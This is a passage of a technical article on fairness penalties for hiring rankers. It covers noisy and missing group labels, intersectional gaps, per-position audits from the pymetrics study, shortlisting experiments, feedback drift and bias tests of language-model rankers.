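| The gap for each job, with its sign | gaps in opposite directions cancel | a per-query penalty |
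| Who gets shortlisted | equal exposure, unequal shortlists | changes to the interface and the task |
| All of the above after each retraining | the gap returns with the same λ | a new λ, and labels from redacted profiles |
| Language-model rankers, with group details swapped | the order changes | re-ordering the finished list |

### Guessed and missing group labels

Employers often do not know applicants' race or sex, and some systems guess instead. US lenders and health insurers estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Random mistakes in these guesses mostly weaken a penalty. If the two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for a random 20% of people, the people labelled as women are 80% women and 20% men. The measured exposure gap is 60% of the true gap, but it has the right sign.

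Mistakes in group labels distort the measured gap more when they occur near the top of a list. In the order man, man, woman, man, woman, woman, the women's true exposure gap is −0.273. If the system labels the first man as a woman, average exposure is 0.561 for the labelled women and 0.531 for the labelled men. The measured gap becomes +0.030, so a two-sided penalty would push women down.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, studied how errors in group labels affect one of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms. In simulations with label accuracy from 10% to 100%, fairness improved with accuracy, and at low accuracy some re-ordered lists were less fair than the originals.

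Ghosh and colleagues re-ordered real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 start-up founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes, using race and gender guessed from names or photographs. On the chess data, one name-based method left the list less fair than no re-ordering. It labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm therefore gave places meant for Hispanic men to other people, and Hispanic men ended up with less representation than before. The guesses worked better on the equestrian data, but still disadvantaged Asian men. NDCG hardly changed in any of these tests, so a designer who watched only ranking quality would have missed the failure. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed labels unless they are extremely accurate.

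Using group probabilities instead of the most likely labels recovers some of the loss. Suppose ten applicants each have a 40% chance of being a woman. Labelling each by the more likely gender gives ten men, although the expected number of women is four. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use the probabilities to limit the expected number of people from each group in every top k. They tested the method on artificial data in which 40% of the people labelled as the minority, and 10% of those labelled as the majority, belonged to the other group. On their scale, where 1 means equal representation, plain sorting scored 0.75. Three existing fair re-rankers scored 0.68 or less when the limits were strict. The new method scored 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the ranking's utility.

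No method can remove all the uncertainty. If two people each have an even chance of being a woman, they will have the same gender half the time, whatever order the system chooses. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that the unavoidable error shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Their method assumes that the probabilities are right, but in one of their tests the probabilities were far off. More than 75% of the images that the classifier rated 25% to 50% likely to show a man did show one. The method still did best in that test, scoring 0.81 against at most 0.77 for the existing re-rankers.

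Guessed group labels may do less harm in training than in re-ranking. Gupta (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, improved fairness for substitute groups related to the real ones and found that the gains carried over to the real groups fairly well. A training penalty only has to push the model in the right direction on average, whereas a re-ranker moves individual people based on their labels. But Gupta's experiments did not involve ranking, so the result needs checking for each ranker.

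Missing group labels weaken the penalty. *FairSplit* (2026), a method for image classification, tested this by deleting group labels at random. Images without group labels contributed only to the ordinary loss.

| Share of group labels missing | Gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 83.3 |
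| 70% | 46.5 | 84.4 |

Without any fairness term, the gap was 52.8. Anyone who reads only the precision column would think that the model was improving.

An auditor can estimate how many women are in a set of results without knowing which people are women, so measuring a gap takes less information than closing it. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of women, mistakes 10% of men for women, and labels 30 of the top 100 results as women. If x is the true number of women, 0.8x + 0.1(100 − x) = 30, so x is about 29. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) uses estimates of this general kind, known as quantification, to measure ranking fairness across many queries and more than two groups. The simple calculation above fails if the classifier's error rates are different at the top of the list than elsewhere.

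An auditor should also measure how much the audit's results vary with the random seed. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends comparing the difference between a run with missing labels and one with complete labels to the difference between two complete-label runs with different seeds. If the two differences are equally large, the missing labels may have had no effect.

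### Combinations of traits

When an employer interviews the top 50 of 250 applicants, a ranker can give women and men the same chance of an interview, and Black and white applicants the same chance, and still exclude Black women.

| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 160 | 30 | 19% |
| White women | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Black men | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Black women | 10 | 0 | 0% |
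| All women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All men | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All Black applicants | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All white applicants | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A penalty on the gap by sex plus a penalty on the gap by race would be 0 here. The obvious remedy is to treat each combination as a group of its own and penalise its distance from the average:

U = Σ (rate of combination g − overall rate)²

For this table U is 0.045, and Black women account for 0.040 of it. If all four combinations of sex and race have the same rate, there is also parity by sex and by race, as Ghosh and colleagues point out for their own measures.

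One job proves little when a group is small. A random draw of 50 from these 250 applicants would leave out all ten Black women about 10% of the time. Random draws would do this in three separate jobs only about once in a thousand times. The designer should therefore pool results for small combinations of groups over many similar jobs before drawing a conclusion. The penalty needs larger batches for the same reason.

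Some methods handle combinations directly. Mehrotra and Vishnoi ranked the chess players for equal representation of four combinations of race and gender, both guessed from names. Their method scored 0.67 and the existing re-rankers about 0.61, and every method beat plain sorting. They used only two categories of race, white and non-white, and a different fairness target from Ghosh and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies' results on the same players seem to conflict. Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023), in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, change the training data instead. They train the ranker on alternative versions of the candidates' profiles, created to make the ranking more diverse across combinations. The trained ranker needs no group labels to rank new applicants.

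Nobody can list in advance every trait on which a ranker might be unfair. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) re-ordered lists to be fair by age and sex together, then checked them for fairness by housing status. The re-ordering did not guarantee fairness by housing status because it had not used that trait. Adding random noise to the order improved balance on traits the algorithm was not given. Noise lowers ranking quality, so it is better suited to traits the employer cannot collect than to those it can.

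### Gaps that cancel across jobs

A pooled penalty can reach zero while men rank higher for some jobs and women for others. An auditor can detect this by averaging the signed gap within each type of job. With 25 lists of three men and three women for one type of job, an average beyond about 0.08 in either direction is worth investigating, because that is twice the average's standard deviation under random ordering. The main remedy is to penalize each query's own gap, as in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*.

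The largest real example comes from hiring software that scores applicants and recommends those above a cut-off. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Every applicant played online games designed by the vendor pymetrics, whose models scored the results.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a failure when a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%. Of the 772 positions with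 enough data, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

Grouping positions by occupation was not fine enough to reveal this. The next table covers Black applicants.

| Occupation | Ratio for the whole occupation | Positions tested | Failed, without correction | Failed, with correction |
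| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 26.5% | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

A model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs looks balanced on average, as Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

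Pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model during training, and outside researchers who examined seven of its models found that the company had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. This is evidence that a model made fair in training may not stay fair in use. The study does not establish why. One possible reason is that the applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the training data, who were the client's current employees and random profiles from Pymetrics's database.

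The true number of failing positions is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants did not give their race and the researchers could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether a gap reflected a difference in suitability. They recommend that auditors test each position separately, and note that New York City's guidance appears to merge data across positions and employers.

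Testing by position still does not detect individuals whom every model scores low. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Group parity in every list would not help these people, because others from their group could fill the group's share of places each time.

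A ranker may also favour women on one feature and disfavour them on another, so that the effects cancel and the groups' overall results match. Ferrara describes a test for this, which breaks each score down into each feature's contribution and trains a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the features are contributing differently to the groups' scores. This is a demanding standard, because almost any useful feature on which the groups differ will reveal something about group membership.

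### Exposure that does not lead to interviews

A parity penalty equalises the chance of being seen, but whether that also equalises the chance of being hired depends on the person reading the list. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose from ranked candidates. Fairer ranking generally raised the selection rates of under-represented candidates, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

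Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, examined the reasons in an experiment with 142 crowdworkers in Europe. The participants shortlisted one or three people from lists of 10 or 20 for ten jobs. Half of the invented candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey, and the researchers designed both halves to be equally qualified. They ordered the lists by fitness for the job, to favour Europeans, or to favour non-Europeans by the same amount. The table shows how much lower the non-Europeans' chance of being shortlisted was.

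| Order | All conditions | Conditions where participants relied most on rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By fitness | 12% | 19% |
| Europeans favoured | 22% | 41% |
| Non-Europeans favoured | 1% | 2% |

Ordering by fitness gave the two groups almost equal exposure, yet the Europeans still did better. Giving the non-Europeans much more exposure only brought them level with the Europeans. A designer could use this to argue for a target beyond equal exposure. But the extra exposure would compensate for employers' bias at the expense of the other candidates, and it would be harder to defend in court than equal exposure.

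Most of the disadvantage fell on recent migrants, whose profiles named foreign institutions and used less common job terms. Participants shortlisted them 12% of the time, compared with 18% for non-Europeans with European degrees and employers and 17% for Europeans. Part of the difference came from wording, since raters who saw the profiles without names or organisations also scored the recent migrants slightly lower (3.04 against 3.28 out of 5), although the researchers had meant the profiles to be equal.

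The task and the interface also affect how much people rely on rank. If participants had ignored rank, half of the shortlisted people would have come from the lower half of the list. The actual share was 31% when candidates were similar in quality and 18% when they varied widely. Showing full profiles instead of making people click for details, a change that is easy to make, raised that share from 22% to 27%. Telling participants that an AI had chosen the candidates made no significant difference. The main limitation is that the participants were crowdworkers judging invented people. The researchers also interviewed 12 recruiters, but did not measure real hiring decisions.

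*Fair ranking*, a critical review by Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), lists further reasons why exposure may be worth little. An applicant gains nothing from a high position after the employer has filled the vacancy. A seller can create copies of a profile to collect exposure intended for others under a fairness rule. Even a place on the shortlist may not be enough. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* reports that a certification scheme for diverse shortlists at law firms had no noticeable effect on diversity. An employer should therefore record each group's rate at every stage, from position to shortlist, interview and offer, and look for the stage where the gap between groups appears.

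### Drift and feedback

A parity penalty acts only during training, so it can't correct a deployed ranker when the applicants change. A change in the mix of groups can be enough to change the gap between them. For example, a scoring function that always puts women slightly ahead of men produces a larger gap when women are the smaller group.

Retraining can make matters worse if the new labels come from users' clicks. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) describes how users may click less on one group's items even when both groups have the same exposure and are equally good. Suppose three men and three women each have a relevance of 0.79, and the ranker gives each group an average exposure of 0.551. If employers undervalue women by a fifth, the expected click rate is 0.435 for the men and 0.348 for the women. Dividing both rates by 0.551 to correct for position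 gives relevance labels of 0.79 for the men and 0.63 for the women, because the correction removes the effect of position but not of prejudice.

Suppose we now retrain the ranker to maximise NDCG − λ × |exposure gap|. When all six people had the same label, any positive λ favoured mixing the groups. With the new labels, moving a woman above a man raises this objective only if λ exceeds about 0.10. So a ranker with λ = 0.05 would put all three men first, and the exposure gap would return to −0.319, although neither the applicants nor the penalty weight had changed.

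Early exposure can compound in the same way, because users tend to choose what others have chosen. Patro and colleagues note that early evidence suggests continually rebalancing exposure does not solve this.

As a practical defence, the designer can keep a set of labels that users' clicks cannot influence. Fabris and colleagues collected such labels by having raters judge each profile with names and organisations hidden. After each retraining, the designer can measure the gap and the ranking quality against these labels, and choose λ again if either has changed by more than chance would explain.

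### Language models as rankers

*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluations, says that studies of fairness in language-model ranking are lacking. It describes one that compared language models with older neural rankers and found that both preferred queries associated with women and with Europe. The survey also reports that Mistral-7b, a small model from 2023, instead favoured male items among the relevant ones.

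*Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) had models rank candidates for a kidney. It used Borda scores, which give each candidate points according to rank, and compared the groups' totals. Every model ranked Asian and female candidates higher when the prompt told it to ignore medical viability. The results also depended on the model, the prompt and the number of points for each rank. As with the position discount, an auditor should therefore try several point scales. The models in both tests are now old, and the direction of their bias is weak evidence about current ones.

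A more direct test is to change sensitive attributes and compare the rankings. *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (2023) changes the attributes of the user who asks for a ranking and checks whether the list stays the same. A hiring auditor can instead change the applicants' attributes, for example by running the same résumé with a man's name and then a woman's. Changing only the name is not enough, because models can also infer gender and ethnicity from hobbies and languages. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the résumés in the prompt and repeat each run, to separate a group effect from ordinary variation.

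There is much less evidence on closing the gaps than on finding them. For a model that ranks only from a prompt, the options are to change the prompt or re-order the result. Results from recommenders suggest that steering a language model can work. *FACTER* reduced fairness violations on both of its datasets, but neither involved job applicants. A designer who fine-tunes a language model with a ranking loss can add an exposure penalty in the usual way. How much this lowers ranking quality is unknown, so the designer would have to train the same model with and without the penalty and compare the two.
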